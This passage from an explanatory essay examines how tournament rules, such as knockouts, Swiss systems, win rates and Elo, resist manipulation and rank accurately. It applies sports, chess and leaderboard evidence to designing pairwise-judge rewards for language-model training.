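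Monotonicity does not stop two competitors from fixing the match between them. Two e-sports teams with the same sponsor, for example, may care only that one of them wins the prize. Schneider and colleagues measure this manipulation by how much the pair's combined chance of winning the tournament rises when they change the result of their match.

### The one-third bound

No Condorcet-consistent rule can keep this gain below one third in every tournament. The proof uses only B, C and D from the example, where B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Their chances of winning sum to 1, so the combined chances of the three pairs sum to 2, and at least one pair has a combined chance of 2/3 or less. Whichever of the two won their match can lose it deliberately. The other then beats both opponents and must win under any Condorcet-consistent rule, so the pair's combined chance rises to 1, a gain of at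 least 1/3. Adding players who lose to all three extends the proof to larger tournaments.

A randomly drawn knockout never exceeds this limit. If Y would beat X but throws the match, this can help the pair only in brackets where the two meet and Y, after beating X, would have lost to someone later. The spoiler is the last opponent on Y's path who can beat Y. Schneider and colleagues pair each such bracket with two harmless ones, in which throwing the match doesn't help. Exchanging X's part of the bracket with the spoiler's makes Y lose before reaching X. Exchanging Y's part with the spoiler's means that if Y reaches X, Y can win the title without help. With some further exchanges, no harmless bracket appears twice, so a thrown match helps in at most one bracket out of three.

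Giving the title to the player with the most wins, known as the Copeland rule, is much easier to manipulate. For example, suppose seven players are arranged in a circle, each beating the next three, and an eighth loses to everyone. The seven are tied on four wins each, so however the rule breaks the tie, some neighbouring pair has a combined chance of at most 2/7 of taking the title. If the stronger player in that pair deliberately loses their match, the other finishes with five wins and takes the title, which raises the pair's combined chance by at least 5/7.

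The weakness comes from giving everything to first place. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) notes that a lottery with chances proportional to wins is monotone and immune to match-fixing. A thrown match only moves a win from one partner to the other, so their total stays the same. Sports organisers would reject such a lottery because it isn't Condorcet-consistent. In the example, A would take the title only 25% of the time, with 7 of the 28 wins. But training has no title to award, and a win-rate reward is protected against match-fixing in the same way as the lottery.

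Evenly spaced ranks let two players gain by fixing their match, even though these ranks also reward every place. If A threw its match to B, both would have six wins and share first place. Their average places would add up to 3 instead of 4, which would raise their combined reward by 1/7, while their combined win rate would not change. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to prizes for every place, including this evenly spaced scale.

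### Larger coalitions and uncertain results

Larger coalitions can gain more. For k colluding players, Schneider and colleagues prove that the worst-case gain is at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 2/5 for three players. They conjectured that some rule achieves this bound for every k. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) disproved the conjecture by showing that, under any rule, there is a tournament of 1,878 teams in which 939 colluders can gain more than one half. The paper also gives a rule that limits the gain to 2/3 for coalitions of any size, but the rule is not monotone.

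*Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (Dinev and Weinberg, 2023) proved a limit of 31/60 for three colluders in a format that repeatedly picks two surviving players at random and eliminates the loser. Mikšaník and colleagues then designed a rule that lowered the best limit to 1/2, which is still above the lower bound of 2/5.

Random Death Match also does well on a stricter measure, the factor by which a pair can multiply its chance of winning. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) proves that this factor never exceeds 3/2 under Random Death Match, which is the best possible bound for a Condorcet-consistent rule. A random knockout has no such limit. Random Death Match takes N − 1 matches, as a knockout does, but plays them one after another, so eight answers would need seven rounds of judge calls.

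Ding and colleagues also consider partly selfish teams, which throw a match only if the pair's gain exceeds λ times their own loss. In the three-way cycle, a team that throws its match gives up a 1/3 chance of winning the tournament and raises the pair's chance by 1/3, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can deter teams with λ below 1. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) gave a rule that deters teams with λ of at least 11, and Ding and colleagues lowered this threshold to 2.

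All these limits allow for players who know every result in advance. Uncertainty makes match-fixing less profitable. According to Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, if results are independent and no player wins any match with probability above ½ + ε, a pair's gain in a random knockout is at most

ε/3 + 2ε²/3

and no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less. When results are certain, ε is ½ and the formula gives 1/3 again. When the favourite never has more than an 80% chance, the limit is 0.16, and at 60% it is 0.04.

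### Choosing the bracket

In a knockout, an organiser can also manipulate the outcome without changing any result. If only B, C, D and E take part, there are three possible brackets, and each produces a different winner:

| First-round matches | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B–E, C–D | B beats C | B |
| B–D, C–E | C beats D | C |
| B–C, D–E | D beats B | D |

The cycle makes this possible. If A enters the tournament, it wins under every bracket. More generally, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) notes that a player in no cycle can win only if nobody beats that player.

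When match results contain cycles, many different players can win a single-elimination tournament, depending on the bracket. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, prove that a player with the most wins in a round-robin can always win under some bracket. They also study fields of N players with a true order, where the weaker player wins each match with a small fixed probability. If that probability is at least on the order of (ln N)/N and the field is large, there is almost certainly a winning bracket for every player.

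Finding a bracket that makes a chosen player win is NP-hard in general, but eight players have only 315 different brackets, which a computer can check immediately. Sixteen players have about 639 million. Seeding limits the organiser's choice. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) shows that a player who beats all but one opponent may be unable to win under any permitted bracket. When results are random, however, seeding rarely prevents manipulation, and every player is still likely to have a winning bracket at about the same upset rate as without seeding.

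Bracket choice can also place an answer above one that is better by any reasonable reading of the results. Competitor X covers competitor Y if X beats Y and everyone who beats X also beats Y. In the example, B covers E, because B beats E, and A and D beat both. Yet the earlier single knockout ranked E joint third and B joint fifth. Schvartzman and colleagues show that a covered competitor can win a knockout. Ranking by wins in a round-robin always places X above Y, because X beats Y and everyone Y beats.

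### Three ways to resolve a cycle

The Copeland rule leaves B, C and D tied. *Tournament design* reports a theorem by Rubinstein that counting wins is the only ranking method that treats all players alike, never ranks a player lower for winning a match than for losing it, and never lets a match between two players affect the relative order of two others. The Buchholz tie-break lacks the last property. In the Swiss example, it put D above B because of their opponents' other results.

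The Kemeny rule, which Braverman and Mossel also use, chooses the order that overrules the fewest verdicts. With one verdict per pair it cannot rank B, C and D against each other, but with several per pair it can use the margins. If the judge prefers B to C by 8 votes to 0, C to D by 6 to 2, and D to B by 5 to 3, the best order is B, C, D, because it overrules only the narrowest result.

Wang and colleagues base their cycle repair on this rule, but their shortcut of accepting the most lopsided results first can miss the best order. Suppose X beats Y by 7 votes to 1, Y beats both P and Q by 6 to 2, and P and Q both beat X by 6 to 2. The shortcut keeps X above Y, so it must overrule one result involving P and one involving Q, for a total margin of 8 votes. The order Y, P, Q, X is better because it overrules only X's win over Y, a margin of 6. A group of eight is small enough to find the best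 order without the shortcut.

Maximal lotteries resolve cycles by chance. In a generalised game of rock-paper-scissors, two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer wins the direct match scores a point. The maximal lottery is the best random strategy for this game. Schvartzman and colleagues recount that it is unique when every pair has a winner and that a computer can find it efficiently. For B, C and D alone, it gives each a probability of 1/3, like the minimax winner described earlier, while for all eight answers it gives A a probability of 1. Using the eight-answer probabilities as rewards would therefore give A an advantage of 2.65 and every other answer −0.38, which is even steeper than a knockout. The lottery handles cycles at the top well but does not rank the rest.

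### Near-copies

A group may contain several answers that are almost the same. If B has a near-copy, the copy also beats C and loses to D, and the judge calls the match between B and its copy a tie. Without the copy, B, C and D each have a win rate of 0.50 and an equal chance under every rule below. The table shows the results after the copy is added.

| Answer | Win rate | Chance in a random knockout | Chance in Random Death Match | Maximal lottery |
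|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and its copy | 0.50 each | 0.33 together | 0.33 together | 0.33 together |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The copy does not change B's win rate. It raises D's, because D now beats two opponents instead of one, and lowers C's. In GRPO, the original three answers would all have an advantage of zero. With the copy, D's advantage is +1.41 and C's is −1.41, although the judge's preferences among B, C and D have not changed.

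The effect is smaller in a full group. If a copy of B replaces H among the eight answers, the advantages of B, C and D change from 0.67 each to 0.46 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.69 for D. Without a cycle, copies cannot change how the answers rank by win rate, but they still widen the gap between the answers above and below them.

Dinev and Weinberg study such copies as a way to flood a contest with versions of one proposal. Under Random Death Match, the copies gain nothing by fixing matches among themselves. Unless the original is a Condorcet winner, the chance that any copy wins approaches zero as the number of copies grows, because the copies eliminate players who could have eliminated the players that beat them. This chance falls slowly at the group sizes used in training. With six copies of B in a group of eight, a copy still wins 21% of the time, while D wins 75%.

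### What carries over to training

These theorems are about competitors who want to win, so applying them to training takes some inference. Throwing a match has no evident counterpart in training, because one model writes all the answers before the tournament draw. It also could not raise the group's total advantage, which is always zero.

A judge's mistake can have the same effect as a thrown match, so the theory also shows how sensitive a reward is to one wrong verdict. Suppose A and B both cite their sources and the judge wrongly prefers B to A. The sum of their advantages partly determines how strongly training encourages citing sources. With win rates, the mistake raises that sum only from 2.24 to 2.29, and the increase comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the earlier single knockout, where A and B met in the first round, the mistake lowers the sum from 1.19 to 0.24.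 Win rates are therefore safer when several answers share the trait that training should strengthen.

A random draw can favour one answer just as a bracket chosen for that purpose can. In the example, B loses its first match whenever it meets A or D, which happens in two draws out of seven. Such errors average out over many prompts when the draw is random, but seeding can make them systematic. If the judge overrates long answers when it sets the seeds, long answers get easier opponents in every group, and training may reward length even when the later verdicts are fair.

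Near-copies are likely because answers become more alike during training. The most common kind of answer then supplies most of the opponents, so answers that beat it earn higher rewards. This may help the model move away from a common weakness, but in a cycle it causes the rotation from B to D to C described earlier. Counting B and its copy as half an opponent each would restore the tie in the small example, if the developer can detect copies reliably. Stored reference answers can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that performance levelled off or fell slightly with as many as 256 of them, and they suspect that many were redundant.

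The results on cycles apply most directly to reward computation, since a cycle requires only inconsistent verdicts. Equal rewards are still the safer choice when the votes are evenly balanced. When repeated votes show that one preference in the cycle is clearly the weakest, the Kemeny rule has some basis for breaking the cycle there. But if the judge prefers B to C for accuracy, C to D for clarity and D to B for depth, more votes will only confirm the cycle, and the developer must decide how much each quality should count.

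## Simulations of sports formats

The proofs about accuracy give little guidance for groups of eight or sixteen because their constants are too large, but simulations can estimate accuracy at these sizes. A researcher gives each player a true strength, randomly generates match results that favour the stronger player, and compares the final ranking with the true order. Repeating this thousands of times shows how accurate the format is on average. The result depends on the assumed win probabilities, the number of matches each format gets, and the measure of accuracy.

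### Measures of accuracy

Many older studies record only how often the best player wins. To score the whole table, researchers often count inversions, which are pairs in the wrong order. For eight answers without ties, Kendall's tau is 1 − inversions ÷ 14. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, also use weighted inversions, which penalise errors near the top more heavily. Another common measure, Spearman's rank correlation, squares each answer's displacement, so large displacements cost disproportionately more:

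Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared displacements) ÷ (N(N² − 1))

The table applies these measures to four faulty rankings of eight answers.

| Error | Best answer first? | Inversions | Weighted inversions | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | no | 1 | 1.44 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Bottom two swapped | yes | 1 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Best answer last, others in order | no | 7 | 5.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
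| Best answer first, others reversed | yes | 21 | 7.40 | −0.50 | −0.33 |

The last ranking is perfect if only the winner matters, but with evenly spaced rewards it would give six of the eight answers an advantage with the wrong sign. Spearman's correlation fits such rewards best, because it equals the correlation between the advantages the answers receive and those they would receive under the true order. Weighted inversions suit sport, where the top places attract the most attention, but in GRPO swapping the bottom two answers distorts the update as much as swapping the top two.

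### The Swiss system in a field of 32

Sziklai and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison that includes the Swiss system. They simulated 32 players a million times under each of six sets of winning chances. Matches had no draws, and every player always tried to win, which excludes tactics such as deliberately losing early to meet weaker opponents.

| Format | Matches |
|---|---|
| Knockout with placement matches | 80 |
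| Eight groups of four, then knockouts | 112 |
| Draw and process (two knockouts with different draws) | 160 |
| Four groups of eight, then knockouts | 176 |
| Two group stages, then knockouts | 208 |
| Triple knockout (three matches per pairing) | 240 |
| Round-robin | 496 |
| Double round-robin | 992 |
| Swiss, 5 to 14 rounds | 80 to 224 |

Eliminated players keep playing each other in placement matches for the lower places, so everyone plays five matches. The knockout therefore uses as many matches as a five-round Swiss tournament.

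Three of the six models set the better player's chance of winning at

0.5 + s × (difference in rank) ÷ 100

with s equal to 1, 5 or 10 and the chance capped at 1. The other three use the Elo ratings of the entrants in a chess, a football and a tennis competition. The last column of the table gives the chance that the five-round Swiss tournament produces fewer inversions than the knockout.

| Model | Best player beats second-best | Best player beats worst | Swiss has fewer inversions |
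|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 51% | 81% | 64% |
| s = 5 | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| s = 10 | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Chess | from Elo ratings | from Elo ratings | 56% |
| Football | from Elo ratings | from Elo ratings | 67% |
| Tennis | from Elo ratings | from Elo ratings | 71% |

Sziklai and colleagues also found the Swiss system more accurate than every group-based format with the same number of matches, probably because players can recover from an early defeat. A player who loses the first match and wins the next four finishes no higher than 17th in the knockout, but usually finishes near the top in the Swiss system.

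Both the knockout and the draw and process were about as good as the Swiss system at finding the best player, especially when s was 10. At that setting, the best player never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower, so in a knockout it meets few opponents who could beat it.

The Swiss system's advantage was also smaller in evenly matched fields. Averaged over all pairs, the better player wins 61% of matches when s is 1, 87% when s is 5 and 94% when s is 10. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge was right on 78.5% of pairs with tied marks, which is between the figures for s = 1 and s = 5. A judge of that accuracy might therefore benefit from the Swiss system, but less reliably than the 90% and 94% figures suggest.

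### Rematches and seeding

Playing the same opponent again was a poor use of matches. The triple knockout used three times as many matches as the plain knockout but reduced inversions by less than 8% under every model. The draw and process, which gives players new opponents, was more accurate with 160 matches than the triple knockout with 240. A second round-robin helped more, cutting inversions by about 15% in chess and 40% when s was 10, but the players had already faced every opponent in the first.

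These rematches were independent, and neither side had a home advantage, which Sziklai and colleagues note could matter. A judge's position bias works like a home advantage. The simulation is therefore evidence against repeating identical comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a second call with the order swapped is worthwhile.

Seeding also helped little. It improved accuracy by up to 10% when the organiser knew the true order. To estimate the effect of realistic seeding, Sziklai and colleagues measured how far ratings differed from actual performance in 900 results from six chess events. When they added errors of that size, the improvement fell to at most 3%. Seeding made the draw and process format less accurate, probably because its second draw already depends on the first.

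Which bracket to use is also uncertain. *Tournament design* describes an eight-player example in which the standard bracket gives the second-best player a higher chance of reaching the final than the best player. If both win their first-round matches, the best player meets the fourth or fifth seed in the semi-final, while the second-best may meet the sixth.

A seeded knockout of eight candidate answers takes two more matches than a three-round Swiss tournament. But the 3% figure probably understates the value of Zhang and colleagues' seeding, because their preliminary scores also break ties, whereas the simulation used placement matches for that.

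### Why other studies rated the Swiss system lower

According to *Tournament design*, earlier simulations found the Swiss system weak. One of these studies, *May the best man win* (Appleton, 1995), measured how often the best of 8 or 16 players won. Appleton favoured a seeded draw and process when there was time for only a few games, and a double round-robin when players were closely matched and more games were possible. Most of the disagreement about the Swiss system comes from differences in what the studies measured, since Sziklai and colleagues also found no clear Swiss advantage in picking a winner. The number of matches matters too. Appleton's Swiss tournaments had five rounds, or 20 matches for eight players, while a double round-robin takes 56. Even so, the draw and process was not always better at finding the winner in the simulations with 32 players.

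The other negative result comes from simulations in which the better player wins every match. In *Reaper Tournament System*, Bao, Xiong and Iida (2018) simulated a three-round Swiss tournament for all 40,320 ways of placing eight players in the draw. The tournament always ranked the best and worst players correctly, but it placed the second-best player correctly in 62% of draws and the fourth-best in only 33%. Bao, Xiong and Iida therefore judged its ranking reliable only for first and last place, and a 2020 follow-up repeated this view.

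The knockout has the same weakness, but it is less visible when players share places, because a player in the bottom tier counts as correctly placed if they belong anywhere from fifth to eighth. To remove this difference, the next table breaks shared places at random and shows the average number of players, out of eight, who end up in exactly the right place. The figures follow from the counts by Bao and colleagues, except for the knockout with placement matches, which needs a separate calculation.

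| Format, without upsets | Matches | Players in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 2.8 |
| Knockout with placement matches | 12 | 4.5 |
| Swiss | 12 | 4.7 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 4.9 |
| Reaper tournament | 15 to 17 | 8 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 8 |

On this measure, the Swiss system is slightly better than a knockout with the same number of matches, as in the larger simulation. Double elimination does slightly better with two more matches, but it is accurate mainly at the top. It always places the first two correctly and leaves the last four in two tied pairs.

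The reaper tournament, Bao and colleagues' own design, finds the weakest player, removes it, and uses the recorded defeats to decide who could be the next weakest. It needs about as many matches as merge sort and is likewise limited by its reliance on every recorded result being right.

Other studies mainly compare round-robins with knockouts, and nearly all favour the round-robin. *Tournament design* reports that Scarf, Yusof and Bilbao (2009) simulated 32 football teams and found that a double round-robin was the most accurate format and a knockout the least accurate. McGarry and Schutz (1997) found that an unseeded knockout ranked eight players poorly, while a round-robin or an accurately seeded double elimination did well. In simulations of the Czech ice hockey league, adding playoffs after a double round-robin lowered the strongest team's chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%.

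These results mainly show that more matches give a better ranking. A round-robin of 32 entrants has six times as many matches as a five-round Swiss tournament. The results don't contradict the case for the Swiss system, which none of these studies tested.

The round-robin's advantage also depends on the field of players. *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (Ryvkin and Ortmann, 2008) studies how the best player's chance of winning varies with the number of players, the noise and the distribution of strength. When a few players are far better than the rest, adding players can either raise or lower that chance. An earlier version, *Three prominent tournament formats* (2006), adds costs for time and measurement, and the preferred format depends on both. In training, these costs correspond roughly to sequential rounds and judge calls.

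### Sorting algorithms under noise

A developer could use a sorting algorithm instead of a tournament. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) gave each item a random value from 0 to 100 and added noise to both values before every comparison, so a comparison was most likely to be wrong when the two values were close. The authors measured accuracy by how many places, on average, an item finished from its true position.

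With 50 items and noise of up to 10 points in either direction, three methods offered the best trade-offs. The round-robin was the most accurate, the Swiss system used the fewest comparisons, and merge sort was in between. Insertion sort was slow and inaccurate because one wrong comparison could misplace many other items.

The methods' ranking by accuracy changed with the noise level. The Swiss system was among the worst at low noise, because its few rounds cannot produce a complete order even from perfect comparisons. At noise of 30 points or more, it was the third most accurate method, because its results deteriorated more slowly than those of the sorting algorithms. This helps explain why it performed poorly for Bao and colleagues, who tested it without noise.

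If the noise is uniform, a level of 10 points makes about 6% of comparisons between random pairs wrong, and a level of 30 points makes about 17% wrong. The error rate of Landesberg's judge on pairs with tied marks corresponds to about 40 points. Training on difficult pairs may therefore be noisy enough for the Swiss system to compare well with sorting. However, that result comes from 50 items, and a Swiss tournament with 50 items has more rounds than one with eight.

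Elmenreich and colleagues also tested a repeated knockout. Each time the knockout produces a winner, it runs again among the players who have lost only to those already ranked, reusing earlier results. When only the top half of the ranking counted, this method was more accurate than the Swiss system but needed slightly more comparisons. When the whole ranking counted, as it does in training, the Swiss system was more accurate and needed fewer comparisons.

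### Choosing better opponents

Swiss tournaments can also differ in how they pair players with equal records. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* compares five pairing rules in 100,000 simulated tournaments with 32 players and seven rounds. Pre-tournament ratings, which contained some error, determined the order of players with equal scores. The rules are listed from most to least accurate by Kendall's tau.

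| Rule | Pairing of players with equal scores |
|---|---|
| Burstein | highest-rated against lowest-rated, then inwards |
| Random2 | random opponents from opposite halves |
| Dutch | top of the upper half against top of the lower half, and so on |
| Random | any opponent |
| Monrad | first against second, third against fourth, and so on |

Accuracy was highest when the rule created large differences in strength within each group, because the stronger player then won more reliably. The earlier point that even matches are the most informative applies to rating systems, which can combine many uncertain results. A Swiss table counts only wins, and one upset also sends both players to the wrong opponents in the next round. Consistent with this explanation, Glickman and Jensen (2005) found that choosing pairings to gain as much information as possible worked better than Swiss pairing only in tournaments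 of at least 16 rounds.

When the simulated players were closer in strength, every pairing rule became less accurate, but Burstein's lead over the official Dutch system grew. Nearly all matches between such players are hard to predict under the Dutch system, while Burstein still creates some uneven ones.

If the Swiss tournament of Zhang and colleagues randomly pairs answers with the same record, it uses the second-worst rule in the table. Burstein and Random2 would require a provisional ranking of the answers. Giving each answer one pointwise score could produce that ranking with eight calls, although similar answers often receive equal scores.

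### Small groups of similar answers

These results may not carry over to training, where fields are smaller, and *Tournament design* identifies the effect of field size on accuracy as a gap in the research. A three-round Swiss tournament of eight answers plays 43% of all pairs, about the same share as fourteen rounds with 32 players. But each answer has only three results instead of fourteen, so one wrong verdict matters much more. Sixteen answers with four rounds have the same problem. In a simulation by Csató and Sziklai, the best of sixteen teams had a 71.5% chance of beating any other, but further rounds at one stage raised its chance of finishing first only from 67% to 71%.

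These simulations nearly always assume a true order to recover, so they don't measure a problem that arises when answers are similar in quality. A three-round Swiss tournament of eight that always pairs equal records and has no ties produces the same set of win counts even if all eight answers are equally good and the judge chooses at random. If training uses the win counts as rewards, the advantages are then +1.73 for the winner, ±0.58 for the middle six and −1.73 for the last answer, exactly as with a perfect judge. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation shrinks such random updates with round-robin win rates but not with Swiss win counts, which may partly explain the Swiss system's poor result in a training experiment.

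The simulations also draw each result independently, so they leave out biases that affect many matches in the same way. Sziklai and colleagues also assume that there are no cycles in which A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

The finding most likely to carry over is that facing new opponents is more useful than repeating the same match. With 24 judge calls, a developer could run three Swiss rounds with every pair judged in both orders, or judge 24 of the 28 pairs once. In the second design, each answer would meet six opponents and could appear first against three of them, which would partly balance the judge's position bias. All 24 calls could run at the same time, because the pairings would not depend on earlier results. Sports organisers call this design an incomplete round-robin, and according to *Tournament design*, there is no known study of its accuracy.

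## What real competitions and public leaderboards show about gaming

The simulations of sports formats assumed that every player tries to win. Real competitors sometimes lose on purpose, seek out weak opponents or enter the same contest several times. Candidate answers cannot plan any of this, but each case points to a rule that rewarded something other than quality, and such a rule can distort training too.

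### Losing to get an easier opponent

At the 2012 Olympics, badminton pairs played in groups before a knockout stage. In one group match, both pairs tried to lose because the loser would face a weaker pair in the knockout (Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner, 2023). Officials disqualified the players. The incentive arose because the bracket places for each group's winner and runner-up were fixed in advance. Winning a group usually brings an easier opponent, but second place can be better if a strong pair has unexpectedly finished second in another group.

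The players were easy to catch because both pairs were trying to lose. If only one pair had wanted to lose, it could have made a few plausible errors and the loss would have looked ordinary. The case therefore shows that competitors act on the incentive to lose, but not how often they do.

The Swiss system creates a similar incentive in every early round, since a worse record brings weaker opponents. Chess players call a deliberate early draw or loss a Swiss gambit. When former world champion Viswanathan Anand recovered strongly from a first-round upset at the 2019 Grand Swiss, commentators said he had "played the gambit". An honest defeat followed by a recovery looks the same in the results as a gambit, so tournament records cannot show how common gambits are.

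Cseh and colleagues instead simulated how often the gambit would benefit a player. Their standard tournament had 32 players with ratings between 1000 and 2600, five rounds, and pairings made by official chess software. For each match in the first three rounds, they replayed the rest of the tournament with one player giving up half a point or a full point while everyone else tried to win. The player could wait until all other matches in the round had finished before deciding, which made the gambit easier.

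In one version, the ratings and colours fully determined every result, and an average tournament offered 12 chances for a profitable gambit, each worth a little over two places. With eleven rounds, there were 54 chances, each worth about three places. In the other version, results were random, with probabilities based on almost four million real games. Cseh and colleagues simulated the rest of the tournament 200 times for each choice and counted a gambit as promising only if it gave a significantly better average place. Almost none qualified, and those that did brought no gain on average. A player who tries the gambit loses points immediately, while the benefit depends on predicting several later results.

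Gambits also had little effect on the accuracy of the whole ranking in these tournaments, but they can reduce it more in a small one. Cseh and colleagues give an example with eight players and three rounds in which the fourth-best player loses the first match on purpose and finishes one place higher. The number of pairs in the wrong order rises from one to four, which lowers Kendall's tau from 0.93 to 0.71. A judge's mistake in the first round of a training tournament could have the same effect.

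### Bouts that matter more to one side

In a professional sumo tournament, each wrestler fights fifteen bouts. A wrestler who finishes with eight wins normally rises in the rankings, and one who finishes with seven normally drops, so the eighth win is worth far more than the others. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has much more to gain from winning than an opponent who already has eight wins.

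Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, found that wrestlers in this position won much more often than their records predicted. Extra effort could explain that, but the wrestlers who had needed the win also lost more often than expected the next time they met the same opponent, which suggests that they were repaying a favour. The pattern also weakened when the press was covering match-rigging. This is strong evidence that wrestlers threw some bouts, but it can't show which ones, because wrestlers who need a win also win honestly.

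The trade is worthwhile because the reward jumps at the eighth win. Win-rate rewards have no such jump, but a training reward given only to the top half of a group would have one. One wrong verdict near the cut-off could then matter more than several wrong verdicts elsewhere.

### Playing weak opponents for rating points

A chess rating measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool. When everyone has the same K, games just move points between players, so a closed group gains points only when newcomers join. If newcomers start with ratings above their true strength, the best player in the group can collect the surplus, and without games against outsiders, the error persists. Claude Bloodgood, an inmate of a Virginia prison, became one of the highest-rated players in the country in the 1990s, with a US rating above 2700, mainly by playing other prisoners. People dispute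 whether he arranged any results, but his rating could have become inflated even if every game was honest.

The opposite, deflation, happens when newcomers start too low, improve and take points from established players. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, tried to correct this in March 2024. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, about 350,000 players were due a one-off change, with increases of up to 400 points. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* explains that the increase applied to ratings between 1000 and 2000, and that the lowest possible rating became 1400. FIDE also changed its formula for first ratings, which now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, according to ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations*. These draws work like Newman's imaginary matches in a Bradley-Terry fit.

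Another 2024 change made it easier for top players to gain points from weak opponents. For rating purposes, FIDE treats any gap above 400 points as 400. Before March 2024, a player could benefit from this rule only once per event, but the new regulations removed that limit. The table shows how much the rule benefits the stronger player under the Elo formula with K = 10. The last column assumes the formula predicts the average score correctly.

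| Rating gap | Expected score | Gain from a win, full gap | Gain from a win, 400-point rule | Average gain per game under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Fifty games with an 800-point gap would therefore add about 40 points on average without any improvement in play. Players call this farming. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* reports that FIDE changed the rule because of Hikaru Nakamura's race to qualify for the Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger for the world title. Playing weaker opponents was within the rules. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 grandmasters, and kept the 400-point limit for everyone else. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) explains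 that the change makes it harder for top players to gain points from much weaker opponents and easier to lose points by failing to beat them.

Some affected players objected. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that grandmaster Oleksandr Bortnyk accused FIDE of "stealing" points because the change applied retroactively. In 2026, FIDE also began counting certain faster games towards standard ratings, but that change concerns game length, not the choice of opponents.

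Candidate answers cannot choose their opponents, but lucky pairings in a Swiss or knockout tournament can have the same effect as farming weak opponents. The 400-point rule made Elo more like a count of wins, in which beating a very weak opponent is worth as much as beating a strong one.

### Choosing which model to enter

Public leaderboards for language models have a similar problem, because companies decide which models to submit. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena), fits Bradley-Terry strengths to users' votes between anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the result of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

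Picking the best of several scores biases the result upward even when the variants are equally good, because the highest score is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

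Arena replied that the first gap was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from such error. The second gap is about twice the typical error in such a difference, so the versions may have differed in quality. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is a legitimate use of a leaderboard.

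The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulated gain: about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and it estimates a gain of only about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of twenty 1.87 and the best of fifty 2.25. The three estimates therefore imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points.

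Random voting error can account for Arena's estimate but not for the larger ones. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched comparisons, the error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, which would give the best of fifty identical variants a lead of about 14 points. The larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them. Collecting more votes reduces the gain from random error, but not the gain from these differences.

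Near the top of a leaderboard, a small gain in points can move a model up several places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model was expected to beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place, so an 11-point gain could be worth nearly four places.

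Hays and colleagues also prove that, with enough models and votes, a company can gain by publicly entering copies of a model that has a real chance of finishing first but isn't certain to. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The effect was larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models. Unlike the near-copies discussed earlier, these copies help because of random error, even when there is no cycle.

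Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before voting begins. No model can then score higher than one its company ranked above it. If the company with two identical copies had ranked the copy that scored 1052 above the other, both would have ended with 1052. The company cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so submitting the second gives it almost no advantage. But a company that misjudges its models can lower a good model's score, so Hays and colleagues also offer a version that ignores the company's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models.

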